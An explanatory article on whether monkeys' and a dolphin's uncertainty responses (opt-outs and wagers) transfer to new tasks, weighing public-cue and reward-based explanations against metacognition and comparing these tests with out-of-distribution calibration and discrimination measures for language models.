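# Transfer of uncertainty responses to novel tasks in animals and language models

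## What a transfer test of uncertainty is meant to show

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, as when a student skips an exam question because she doubts her answer. Animals cannot report such doubts in words, so since the 1990s psychologists have given them a response that partly substitutes for a verbal report, such as a paddle that replaces a hard trial with an easy one. A dolphin, rats and monkeys have all learned to use such responses mostly on difficult trials.

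An animal's uncertainty response has at least two possible explanations. The animal may be reacting to its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which sights and sounds tend to go unrewarded. A transfer test is meant to distinguish the two. Experimenters give the animal a task in which it has never used the response, and check whether the response still tracks the animal's accuracy. Researchers run a similar check on language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, by training a model to state its confidence on one kind of question and then testing it on another.

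Any such test has a primary task and an uncertainty response. The subject can get the primary task right or wrong, such as picking the odd-sized circle. The uncertainty response is whatever the subject does to decline a trial or mark low confidence in it. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) sets four requirements for a laboratory demonstration: a primary behaviour that experimenters can score, variation in its accuracy, a second observable behaviour, and an explicit check that the second behaviour correlates with that accuracy. An animal can meet all four through many different mechanisms, and researchers dispute which one it uses.

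### One opt-out trial and one wager

An opt-out is a response that skips the current trial in exchange for a small certain reward or an easier trial. *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown, 2015) describes a touchscreen version. The monkey touches a green square to begin. A target circle, always the same size, appears in one corner of the screen, and three identical distracters fill the other corners. The distracters differ in size from the target by one of five amounts, and at the hardest level they do not differ at all, so the monkey can only guess. Two symbols appear between the circles. If the monkey touches the check mark, the symbols vanish and it may choose a circle. Choosing the target earns two food pellets, while choosing a distracter leads to a black screen and a timeout. If the monkey touches the thumbs-down instead, a red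 rectangle appears, and touching it always earns one pellet.

On a third of the trials, Brown left out the thumbs-down, so the monkey had to take the test. These are forced tests, while chosen tests are those a monkey takes when it could have declined. Forced tests give an estimate of how well the monkey would have done without a choice, which is needed to tell whether it declined the right trials.

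In a wagering test, the subject bets on an answer it has already given. *Monkeys' Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a memory version. A monkey sees six new photographs one at a time. One of them then reappears among eight that the monkey has never seen, and the monkey touches the one it recognises. Before learning whether it was right, it touches a high-risk or a low-risk icon. Choosing the high-risk icon wins three tokens if the answer was correct and loses three if it was wrong, while choosing the low-risk icon wins one either way. The monkey gets food once it has saved enough tokens.

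### From a new task to an inner state

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between public and private cues. A public cue is information that an outside observer could also use to predict success, such as the stimulus, the response time or past reward. A private cue, such as the strength of a memory, is available only to the subject. Hampton gives the example of a psychologist whose friend asks if he could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. He can say yes based on his general expertise, and his friend could have predicted this equally well. But if a colleague asks whether he remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, he has to search his own memory, which no one else can access.

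Hampton applies the distinction to the first animal study in this field, in which a dolphin heard a tone and had to report whether it was exactly 2,100 Hz or lower. Tones just below 2,100 Hz were the hard ones, and the dolphin mostly declined those by pressing a third paddle. But because difficulty depended on pitch, the dolphin could have learned that tones in a certain band brought few rewards and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one. Hampton suggests shifting the whole task upwards, to 3,100 Hz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz, to see whether the dolphin immediately declines the hard trials in the new range. Smith, Redford and colleagues raise the same worry more generally in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, noting that experimenters always train their animals extensively in one stimulus domain and that an animal may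 simply avoid what is aversive there.

Set out in full, the reasoning has four steps.

1. In the training task, particular stimuli may control the uncertainty response.
2. A new primary task removes those stimuli.
3. If the response still follows accuracy, something that the two tasks share must control it.
4. What they share is an internal state of uncertainty.

The first three steps are sound, but the last does not follow from them, because two tasks can share more than an inner state. For example, an animal would still hesitate before difficult choices after most changes of stimulus, and an observer could time that hesitation. Hampton therefore concludes from immediate generalisation only that whatever the experimenter changed was not controlling the response. He thinks experimenters can infer introspection in animals only by ruling out the other possible causes, and he admits that his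 list of these is probably incomplete.

The choice of new task matters because a task can change the stimuli and still show its difficulty on the screen, as when the test moves from circle size to brightness. Brown argues that a memory task is a stronger test because its difficulty depends on what the animal retains from an earlier display, not on the current one.

Some philosophers and psychologists would not conclude that an animal knows it is uncertain even if every public cue were removed. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews two such objections. Josef Perner distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain, and behaviour that fits the second usually fits the first as well. Peter Carruthers and a co-author propose that the animal weighs the risks of the choice, or reacts to a feeling such as anxiety, without representing its own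 ignorance. The paper also argues that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of a public cue should not automatically rule out metacognition.

Failure to transfer is hard to interpret too. An animal might have a usable sense of its own uncertainty but not connect it with a thumbs-down symbol it has only seen beside circles. Surprise at seeing a familiar symbol in a new setting could also change how often the animal uses it. To limit such problems, Brown first trained the monkeys on each new perceptual discrimination without the opt-out, until they reached 85% correct at the easiest level. When the opt-out was added, only its combination with the discrimination was new.

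### Three standards of immediacy

Speed matters because an animal that receives food and timeouts in the new task can learn about the new stimuli from scratch. After enough trials, it will avoid the hard ones whether or not anything transferred. Experimenters have used three standards to deal with this problem.

First-trial transfer is success on the first trial with the new combination of task and opt-out. The animal cannot yet have learned from using the opt-out in that setting, but each animal gives only one yes-or-no result per task. An animal that declines half of all trials at random will appear to succeed half the time, so this standard needs many animals or many tasks.

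First-session transfer is success within the first session, which has enough trials for statistical analysis but also enough for the animal to learn from. In Brown's size task, a session had 180 trials, 36 at each level of difficulty, and the monkey received feedback after each test it took.

No-feedback transfer is success in a new setting before the subject has had any feedback there. An experimenter can approximate it by delaying feedback. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study*, Smith, Redford and colleagues gave feedback only after a block of trials, so the animals could not link a reward or penalty to a particular stimulus.

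Researchers have used "immediate" for all three standards. Brown writes of immediate generalisation and analyses the first session. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, report that macaques transferred their confidence judgments "immediately". Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) use the word in their title, *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*. Readers can't tell from the word alone how much the animals could have learned by then. None of the three standards removes the effect of earlier learning, either. When the thumbs-down first appears beside the brightness displays, a monkey that has practised the brightness task for food already knows which displays less often earn it food.

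### When declining pays

Whether a subject should decline depends on its chance of being right, *p*, and on the payoffs. In the wager described above, the high bet returns an average of 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, tokens. The low bet returns 1, so the high bet is better when *p* is above 2/3. A monkey that guesses among nine photographs has a *p* of 1/9 and would lose more than two tokens per high bet on average.

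In Brown's opt-out task, a test is worth 2*p* pellets on average, where *p* is the monkey's chance of being right, and declining is worth one. Ignoring timeouts, the monkey does better to decline when *p* is below 1/2. A guess among four circles is right a quarter of the time, so it earns half a pellet on average. If the timeout after a wrong answer is as bad for the monkey as losing *c* pellets, it should take the test only when 2*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) exceeds 1, that is, when *p* is above (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*). With *c* equal to 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Brown lengthened the timeouts for monkeys that made poor use of the opt-out, and the final timeouts ranged from half a second to four minutes, so the monkeys did not all face the same problem.

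How often a subject declines depends on the payoffs and its willingness to take risks, as well as its uncertainty. For example, an animal with a 60% chance of being right should take the test in the opt-out task, if it loses nothing from timeouts, but bet low in the wager. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) used formal models to confirm that directly rewarding the uncertainty response makes simpler, associative explanations easier to sustain.

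For this reason, overall rates are poor evidence of transfer. In an invented task with 100 easy and 100 hard trials, a subject gets 90% of the easy trials right and 30% of the hard ones. On forced tests, split evenly between easy and hard trials, it scores 60%. The table compares two ways of using the opt-out.

| Pattern | Easy trials declined | Hard trials declined | Right answers on chosen tests | Accuracy on forced tests |
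|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 60% |
| Selective | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 (78%) | 60% |

The flat subject declines more often, but its declining is unrelated to its accuracy. It might dislike the new task, or press the thumbs-down out of habit. The selective subject declines half of all trials and gains 18 percentage points in accuracy on the tests it chooses. Only the selective pattern is transfer. The flat pattern is a practical concern, because in the first session of one of Brown's new tasks the monkeys declined about 69% of the trials they could decline, with no significant link to difficulty.

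Even the selective pattern might have been produced by anyone who could see the screen. Its chosen and forced accuracy are equal within each level, at 90% and 30%, so the whole gain comes from taking fewer hard trials. If the subject instead took 20 hard trials and got 12 right, where the forced tests would predict six, the display could not have guided that choice, because all the hard trials look about equally hard. A cue that varies from trial to trial, such as memory strength, would then be a better candidate. A noise in the room or an itch could also explain the result, since either can disrupt attention on one trial and not the next.

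### Sensitivity and calibration

Language models can give a numerical confidence for each answer, which lets researchers separate two properties that an opt-out response combines. One is sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it in models with the AUC (area under the curve), where the curve plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off for "confident" moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

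Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, about 70 of them should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is a perfect score. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

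A model can keep either calibration or discrimination in a new domain and lose the other. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%. In the original domain, 90 of the first group and 50 of the second are right, so its ECE is 0 and its AUC is about 0.74. In the new domain, only 60 and 20 are right. The more confident answers are still right more often, and the AUC falls only to about 0.71, but every stated confidence is now 30 points too high and the ECE is 0.30. Under the payoffs of the monkeys' wager, this overconfidence would lower the model's expected payoff. It would bet high at a stated 90%, although its real chance of being right is 60%, below the threshold of 2/3.

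Conversely, a model that gave every answer in that new domain 40% confidence would have an ECE of 0, because 80 of its 200 answers are right, but an AUC of 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. A good calibration score alone is therefore no evidence that a model can pick out its own errors.

Sensitivity scores have their own weakness because they depend on the task. Right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions than when the questions are all moderately difficult. Some animal researchers correct for performance on the primary task. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, a study of four macaques, uses a ratio called meta-*d*′/*d*′, which is the primary-task sensitivity implied by the confidence ratings divided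 by the animal's actual sensitivity on that task.

For a language model, the counterpart of training on the opt-out is often fine-tuning. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with suitable levels of confidence. The transfer test is then an out-of-distribution test, with questions from a domain or format that was absent from this confidence training. For example, the confidence training might use trivia and the test might use arithmetic. The pretraining text may well have contained plenty of arithmetic, so, as with Brown's monkeys, the primary task can be familiar while its combination with the uncertainty response is new. Immediate transfer is easier to test in models than in animals, because researchers normally hold a model's internal settings fixed during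 the test. The model gets no feedback from which to learn the new domain unless the prompt includes marked answers.

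## Four monkeys offered an "uncertain" response in two familiar tasks

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields added an "uncertain" response to two tasks. The four monkeys already knew the response and both tasks, but had never used the response in those tasks. One task was two-choice discrimination learning, in which a monkey finds out by trial and error which of two objects earns food. The other was mirror-image matching to sample, in which it has to match a figure while telling left from right. The monkeys had no extra training before the response was added, but they were significantly less likely to use it on trials where they could have known the answer.

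### What the monkeys brought with them

Washburn, Smith and Shields had been using an uncertain response with rhesus monkeys since the 1990s. They published one such task in 1997, which Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) describe in *Animal Metacognition*. A monkey saw two rectangles filled with lit pixels and reported whether they were equally dense. The program adjusted the difference in density to keep the monkey near the limit of its ability. Two monkeys chose the uncertain response mostly when "same" was hard to tell from "different", and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people doing the same task. In another experiment, published in 1998, monkeys saw a list of items and then either judged whether a further item had been on it or declined to judge.

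According to Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, the uncertain response in the 1997 study led to a trial the monkey was certain to win, and in the 1998 study it sometimes led to a hint or the correct answer. Monkeys that used it too often got a time-out. Because of these benefits, an animal with this kind of training has a reason to try the symbol wherever it appears, whether or not it feels unsure.

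Crystal and Foote also point out that much stays the same from one experiment to the next in this kind of research. They describe monkeys in a related study, by some of the same researchers, that had learned to come to a perch, reach through the cage mesh and steer a cursor with a joystick for food. Such monkeys readily carry old responses into new experiments, which is partly why experimenters can skip the usual training. The phrase "without additional training" is accurate for the 2006 study, but the monkeys did not have to discover what the symbol was for.

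These habits could explain why the monkeys used the symbol at all, but not why they used it more on some trials than on others, which is the result that matters for transfer.

### Why the first trial of a problem is a guess

Two-choice discrimination learning consists of a long series of short problems. Each problem has its own pair of objects, one of which earns food every time the monkey picks it. The monkey sees the same pair for several trials before moving on to a new one. Harry Harlow introduced this design in 1949 to study how monkeys get better at learning, and he gave his animals 344 problems. According to Medin (1972), the standard measure is how much learning within a problem improves as the monkey completes more problems. Psychologists call this improvement a learning set.

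Practice cannot improve a monkey's 50% chance of choosing correctly on the first trial with a new pair, because nothing about the objects reveals which one the experimenter has chosen to reward. Medin notes that the first trial only provides information. The monkey should pick the same object next time if it finds food and switch if it doesn't. Since there are only two objects, an error is as informative as a success.

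Three macaques in a different experiment improved a lot between their first and second runs through a set of new problems. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that they chose correctly on 53.3%, 52.3% and 50% of trials in the first run, none of which differed reliably from chance, and on 81.7%, 92.3% and 80.3% in the second.

This gives the task an advantage over Brown's size discrimination, where only forced tests could measure the monkey's accuracy when it had no choice about taking the test. On the first trial of a discrimination problem, that accuracy is 50% by design. The monkey has had no chance to learn the answer, so the experimenter also knows why it is uncertain.

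### "First trial" and first encounter

Each monkey can be tested for first-trial transfer only once in this task, when it first encounters the uncertain response there. This test is easy to confuse with the first trial of a problem, which occurs 100 times for a monkey that works through 100 problems. A difference in how often the monkey uses the uncertain response on first trials and later ones shows that its use of the response depends on what it could have learned about each pair. The difference does not show how quickly the monkey began to use the response in this way.

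Suppose a monkey declines 10% of trials during its first 20 problems, regardless of their position within a problem. In the next 80 problems, it declines half of the first trials and still only 10% of the later ones. Over all 100 problems, it has declined 42% of first trials and 10% of later ones. That difference would easily reach statistical significance, even though the monkey showed no transfer in the first 20 problems.

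The main result in Washburn and colleagues' summary is a contrast between trials with knowable and unknowable answers. This supports transfer without separate training, but "immediately" in their title suggests faster transfer. Showing that would require the decline rates from each monkey's first few problems, before it had seen what the symbol did in the new task. Even those rates would be noisy, because if four monkeys each declined at random half the time, all four would decline their first trial in one of every 16 experiments on average.

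### Whether declining a guess is worthwhile

In this task, a monkey that guesses also learns the answer for the rest of the problem, so declining a trial on which it can only guess may reduce its total reward. Suppose a problem has six trials, each correct choice earns one pellet, and the monkey never forgets an outcome. If it guesses on the first trial, it can expect half a pellet there and five more afterwards, for a total of 5.5. If declining uses up the trial, the monkey still has to guess on the second one, and its expected total falls to 4.5. A time-out for errors does not change this, because declining only postpones the same risk.

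If the "uncertain" response reveals the correct object, declining the first trial earns nothing on that trial but guarantees the next five pellets. If a time-out is as bad as losing *c* pellets, guessing is worth 5.5 − *c*/2 pellets on average and declining is worth 5, so declining is better when *c* is greater than 1. If the response instead leads to a guaranteed pellet and doesn't reveal the correct object, the monkey could decline all six trials and earn six pellets, unless the experimenter penalised over-use.

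The overall rate of declining on first trials is therefore a poor measure of how well a monkey monitors itself. A monkey that knew it was guessing might still take the trial to learn the answer. If declining taught it nothing, a monkey that declined would be reacting to the poor odds of the present trial and giving up information that could help it on later ones. Comparing first trials with later ones avoids part of this difficulty, since a general liking for the symbol would raise the rate of declining on both.

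### New objects and poor odds

Both objects are new only on the first trial of a problem. Anyone watching the session could see that the pair had changed and predict that the monkey would choose correctly on half of these trials. The trial's position is therefore a public cue, and a monkey could use it in at least two ways.

The monkey might be wary of unfamiliar objects and prefer a familiar symbol to either of them. It would then decline more often on first trials for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Long practice makes this explanation less likely, because a monkey that has worked through many problems has met many new objects without harm. But practice doesn't rule it out, and even a weak preference for the familiar symbol would make the two rates differ.

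Practice makes the other possibility more plausible, that the monkey has learned that new pairs earn food less often. In every problem it had done, whatever the objects, the first trial earned food about half the time and later trials earned it more often. When the uncertain response appeared, the monkey might have used it to avoid trials with new pairs.

Accuracy on first trials cannot distinguish these explanations from self-monitoring either, because the monkey will be right on about half of the trials it answers, whichever ones it declines.

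Comparing chosen and forced tests across whole problems does not help either, since a monkey can raise its accuracy just by taking fewer hard trials. If it scores 50% on the first trial of each problem and 90% on the five later ones, declining every first trial would raise its accuracy from about 83% to 90%, provided the "uncertain" response reveals the correct object.

Later trials are more informative because the monkey sometimes forgets. The three macaques in *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* give a rough idea of how often. If a monkey either remembers the answer or guesses, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, where *k* is the share of trials on which it remembers. The macaques' scores on the second run imply that they were still guessing on about 37%, 15% and 39% of trials. The objects were no longer new, so a monkey that avoided novelty would have no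 reason to decline. A monkey that noticed it had forgotten would decline exactly the trials on which it would otherwise guess, so it would be more accurate on the trials it took than on forced tests.

### What the mirror-image task adds

In matching to sample, a monkey sees one figure, the sample, and then chooses the figure that matches it. In the mirror-image version, the monkey must distinguish a figure from its left-right reversal. The two have the same shape, size and brightness, and many animals confuse them.

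The difficulty in the mirror-image task comes from the relation between figures. If the figures on hard and easy trials are equally familiar, wariness of new objects would not make a monkey decline the hard trials more often. The task is therefore good evidence against the simplest novelty explanation. A monkey that showed the right pattern in both tasks by reacting only to the display would need two separate habits, avoiding new pairs and avoiding mirror images.

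Past reward is harder to exclude. The monkeys had also done this task before, and a mirror-image pair is visible on the screen, so they could have learned that such displays often end without food, just as they could have learned this about new pairs. But they had not learned to give the uncertain response to such displays in either task, so they must have been reacting to something the two kinds of trial had in common, which could have been a low expectation of food.

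Crystal and Foote offer another account that does not require the monkey to assess its own knowledge. They assume that past rewards have given the uncertain response a modest, constant attraction, and that the monkey makes whichever response attracts it most. On the first trial with a new pair, neither object has earned food yet, so the monkey may choose the uncertain symbol. After one rewarded choice, the correct object becomes more attractive. A monkey that cannot decide between a figure and its mirror image would also have no strong preference, so it could choose the symbol there too. Because the symbol's attraction stays constant, the monkey would not need to learn anything new to use it when the task changes.

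The table sets out when each explanation leads one to expect more declining than usual. The last column assumes that declining earns no food.

| Explanation | New pair, first trial | Familiar pair, outcome forgotten | Familiar figures, mirror-image choice | Known answer that pays only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wariness of new objects | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poor past reward for that kind of display | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
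| No strong pull towards either answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two 2006 tasks gave the monkeys the new pair and the mirror-image choice. Together they count against wariness of new objects but don't rule out the other three explanations. Testing a monkey on outcomes it has forgotten would test whether it relies on how the display looks. Testing it on answers it knows, but with unreliable rewards, would test whether it is reacting to doubt or to a low chance of food, since the two coincide whenever every correct choice earns food.

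### The authors' conclusion and the replies

Washburn and colleagues concluded that "monkeys, like humans, know when they do not know" and that monkeys can learn to use a symbol as a general way to indicate uncertainty. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The symbol worked across two tasks that are hard for different reasons, but the monkeys may have used it based on how strongly they favoured an answer rather than on knowledge of their own ignorance.

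Other researchers have mostly discussed the study as one of a group. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, list it among the experiments from which researchers concluded that rhesus monkeys have metacognition, then question whether the usual criteria justify that conclusion. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, cites it as a case of immediate generalisation but argues that models without metacognition make such tests less promising. Subias and colleagues, more favourably, count it among the generalisation tests that confirmed earlier findings. However, their summary of those tests describes monkeys declining after long delays or when they had seen no sample, which matches neither task in the 2006 study.

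Smith and colleagues, whose first author also worked on the 2006 experiment, defend the wider research programme against the charge that some stimulus always controls the response. They think the important factor is the kind of judgment the animal is unsure about. They regard doubt about an abstract relation or a faint memory as very different from a reaction to an unpleasant sight, and they object to calling every such state a stimulus. They also argue that errors and penalties are a normal way for an animal to learn the limits of its knowledge. By that argument, a monkey that learned from many wrong guesses to be careful with new pairs might still be monitoring its uncertainty.

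Crystal and Foote deny that a sophisticated task calls for a sophisticated explanation. They would allow that the monkey may need an abstract judgment to tell a figure from its mirror image. But once that judgment has produced a weak preference, in their view, a simple competition between responses can explain the monkey's choice. They accept that many experiments in this field can rule out a learned link between a stimulus and a response, but object that the same experiments cannot rule out a response whose attraction is the same for every stimulus.

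## Monkeys that bet on their answers, moved from perception to memory

In Crystal and Foote's explanation, the "uncertain" symbol competes with the possible answers shown beside it. Kornell and colleagues avoided this arrangement by having their two macaques answer first, then bet on the answer on a separate screen. The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual judgments, with everything they needed in front of them, and now had to bet on their memory of photographs.

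### One trial and its tokens

Before the memory task, the monkeys had bet on judgments of line length, number of items and circle size. Son and Kornell described this perceptual betting in 2005. In a line task, for example, a monkey had to touch the longest line on the screen and then bet on whether it had chosen correctly. In the memory task, the monkey saw a series of six photographs without knowing which one would return. It then had to pick that photograph out of a set of nine and bet on its choice as before. A high bet won three tokens if the choice was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet always won one.

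A monkey that bets high on two right answers and low on a wrong one gains seven tokens. If it had bet high all three times, it would have gained only three.

Because the monkey answers every trial, the experimenter can compare its accuracy on trials with high bets and trials with low bets without using forced tests.

Kornell and colleagues rewarded every low bet because their monkeys were otherwise reluctant to make one. The guaranteed reward made the bets usable, but it also gave the monkeys a reason other than doubt to choose the low-risk icon.

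### The result with photographs

The Association for Psychological Science reports that in the new task, high bets correlated strongly with right answers and low bets with wrong ones. Kornell and colleagues describe the transfer as immediate, both to a new perceptual task and to the photographs. In another experiment in the paper, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

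In the line task, a monkey could learn to bet low whenever the lines looked alike, but that rule is of little use in a memory task with nine different photographs.

The monkeys received feedback because they saw their tokens change after each bet. But the photographs were new, so a monkey could not learn that it tended to lose tokens on a particular picture. It could only learn about things that recurred from trial to trial, such as a picture's place in the sequence. For example, if a monkey remembers the last of the six pictures best, an observer who had watched the sequence could also predict when the monkey would succeed.

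An experimenter can detect strong transfer in fewer trials than weak transfer. The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the answer was right and whether the bet was high. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If bets and accuracy are unrelated, phi will fall within about 1.96/√*N* of zero in 95% of sessions with *N* trials. A correlation of 0.4 therefore falls outside this range after about 25 trials, but a correlation of 0.2 needs about 100, by which time the monkey has seen the outcomes of that many bets in the new task.

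### What a separate betting screen rules out

*A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) explains how competition between responses can look like doubt. Suppose an animal has to judge whether a display has more or fewer than a certain number of dots. If the opt-out is on the same screen, the animal can use it as a middle answer for displays near the boundary. It will then decline mostly hard trials without being unsure.

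A bet placed after the answer can't work as a middle answer, because the monkey has already committed itself. A weak attraction to the answers also doesn't easily explain bets that follow accuracy. If each betting icon is equally attractive on every trial, the monkey should bet high just as often after wrong answers as after right ones. For its bets to follow its accuracy, the monkey must carry some information from the answer to the betting screen.

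That information might be the monkey's sense of how well it remembered the photograph, or it might be how long the monkey took to answer, which is a public cue.

Suppose a monkey answers 100 trials quickly and 100 slowly, and gets 80 of the quick ones and 40 of the slow ones right. It bets high after every quick answer and low after every slow one. It therefore bets high on 80 of its 120 right answers (67%) and on only 20 of its 80 wrong ones (25%), which gives a phi of 0.41. But among the quick answers, it bets high on all 20 wrong ones as well as all 80 right ones.

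If quick answers are more often right with both lines and photographs, a monkey that learned with lines to bet more on its quick answers could do the same with photographs from the first trial. To test that explanation, an experimenter has to compare the monkey's bets on right and wrong answers that took equally long.

In an eye-movement task, two monkeys learned within a few weeks to bet well on their decisions, and neither visual cues nor reaction times explained their bets. They had learned to bet in that same task, so the experiment did not test transfer.

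### Bets placed before the test

Another way to exclude response time is to have the monkey bet before it answers. Morgan, Kornell, Kornblum and Terrace (2014) did this with two rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers. In a new memory task, the monkeys first bet after answering, and both transferred the skill. The experimenters then moved the bet before the test, so that each monkey had to bet on whether it would succeed. One monkey bet appropriately straight away, and the other did so only after the experimenters eliminated a response bias.

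A response bias is a preference for one option regardless of the trial, and a strong one can hide what the animal knows. If a monkey bets high on 98 trials out of 100, there are only two low bets to compare with its accuracy, so the experimenter can't tell whether the monkey has no sense of its memory or just dislikes betting low. It was reasonable to remove the bias before drawing a conclusion, but doing so also gave the monkey more practice, which makes its success weaker evidence of transfer. The evidence that macaques can immediately switch from betting after a test to betting before it therefore comes from one animal.

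Even that animal had already practised the memory task with the later bet, so only the timing of the bet was new. The change still mattered because, as Morgan and colleagues point out, people can be good at judging their past answers without being good at judging their future ones, and the same might be true of an animal.

Monkeys that bet early can still use one public cue, the appearance of the picture they have to remember. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested whether they do. The monkeys saw a line drawing and had to find it again among four pictures, betting before the choice in some sessions and after it in others. They bet high more often when they were right. The experimenters then showed half the drawings in black on white and half in light grey. Contrast had no effect on accuracy, but the monkeys bet high more often on the black drawings. People make a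 similar mistake with words in large print, which they expect to remember better but don't.

The effect of contrast was small, so Ferrigno and colleagues looked for other features that might affect the bets. They analysed only correct trials, so that differences in accuracy could not produce the effects. The monkeys bet high more often on drawings with more edges and on drawings that differed more from the rest of the set. Both effects appeared whether the monkeys bet before or after choosing, and remained after controlling for response time. When the monkeys bet after choosing, they also bet high less often if the wrong pictures resembled the right one.

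Response time was therefore not the only influence on these monkeys' bets, but the others were also public cues. Public cues could also have influenced bets on the photographs that Kornell and colleagues used. With lines and circles, a monkey could learn to bet high when the right choice stood out from the others. It might then bet high on photographs that had stood out in the sequence. Since striking photographs are probably easier to remember, its bets would follow its accuracy even if it never assessed its own memory.

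Past reward could explain the mistake with contrast, although Ferrigno and colleagues argue that the mistake counts against such explanations because betting on contrast earned the monkeys less food. Their analysis also found that the monkeys were more accurate with complex and distinctive drawings, so betting high on conspicuous pictures was usually rewarded. A monkey with that habit could extend it to black drawings, even though it didn't earn more food there. Ferrigno and colleagues argue more convincingly that the mistake doesn't show that monkeys lack access to their own memories, since people also rely on how conspicuous something is and can still reflect on what they were thinking.

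### Monkeys that hardly varied their bets

Kornell and colleagues and Morgan and colleagues each tested two monkeys. Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, tried a similar bet with 17 capuchins and five rhesus macaques, and most of the monkeys settled on one wager. The monkeys bet in the same task in which they had learned to bet, so the study did not test transfer, but it does show that the skill can be hard to establish.

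On each trial, a monkey saw a picture for one second and had to find it among four about ten seconds later. It bet before the test, either as soon as the picture disappeared or at the end of the delay. A high bet brought four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second timeout for a wrong one, while a low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout. During training, the monkeys saw only one betting option at a time, to learn what each led to. Four capuchins did not pass this stage, which left 18 monkeys.

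In the first test phase of 2,000 trials per monkey, accuracy did not differ significantly between high and low bets. The second phase used pictures in two sizes. Of the 16 remaining monkeys, 11 bet high on at least 90% of trials and three bet low on at least 90%.

In the third phase, about 30% of Beran and Friedlein's trials used red pointed shapes that were difficult to tell apart. The monkeys got 75.9% of the ordinary pictures right but only 28.4% of the shapes, where guessing would give 25%. A monkey that could judge its chances should have bet low on the shapes, but 12 of the remaining 15 monkeys bet high on at least 90% of trials, and two bet low on at least 90%.

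The exception was a capuchin called Nala, who bet high on 71% of trials. Beran and Friedlein's breakdown suggests that she was responding to the timing of the bet, although they see some discernment in her choices. She bet high on about 99% of trials when the bet came after the delay, and on fewer than half when it came before. Timing had no significant effect on the monkeys' accuracy in that phase, so she had no obvious reason to bet so differently.

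### Overload or weak incentives

Beran and Friedlein think the monkeys probably could not keep a picture in mind and weigh up a bet at the same time. In the first phase, the monkeys were a few percentage points more accurate when only one wager was available and they had no choice to make, which fits this explanation, but the difference disappeared in the later phases. Beran and Friedlein doubt that poor motivation was to blame, since the monkeys sat through many long timeouts. They accept that the contrast between two and four pellets may have been more noticeable to the monkeys than anything else in the task.

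The payoffs also gave the monkeys less reason to vary their bets than the token wager would have. A wrong high bet led to a timeout but took away no pellets, so a monkey that cared only about the number of pellets per trial should always have bet high, however bad its memory was. Timeouts matter only if the monkey dislikes waiting or considers the food it could have earned in that time.

The table estimates how much difference this makes. It uses the accuracy figures from the third phase, with 70% ordinary pictures and 30% shapes, and assumes each trial takes 15 seconds before any timeout. The token column applies Kornell and colleagues' payoffs to the same accuracy figures.

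| Betting rule | Tokens per trial | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | 0.70 | 5.6 |
| Always low | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| High on pictures, low on shapes | 1.39 | 6.2 |

A monkey that switched from always betting high to betting low on shapes would earn almost twice as many tokens but only about 11% more pellets per minute. It might not notice such a small gain, or might not find it worth the effort.

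Incentives are not the whole explanation, though. The capuchins that almost always bet low were following the least profitable of these three rules, and Shields and colleagues (2005) had already used a similar scheme of rewards and timeouts successfully in the same laboratory. Their monkeys judged whether a display was dense or sparse, then chose between two levels of confidence. Both monkeys used the two levels appropriately, one almost exactly as people did, but neither used three levels as people did. This fits the view in *Metacognition in Humans and Animals*, a 2009 review, that such feats are impressive but somewhat limited by human standards.

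### How common the skill is

Kornell et al. and Morgan et al. could test transfer only because their monkeys had already learned to bet. Their results show that at least some macaques can transfer betting to a new task, but each experiment tested only two monkeys, too few to estimate how many others could. If most monkeys are like those in the 2025 experiment, many would never learn to bet, so they could not be tested for transfer.

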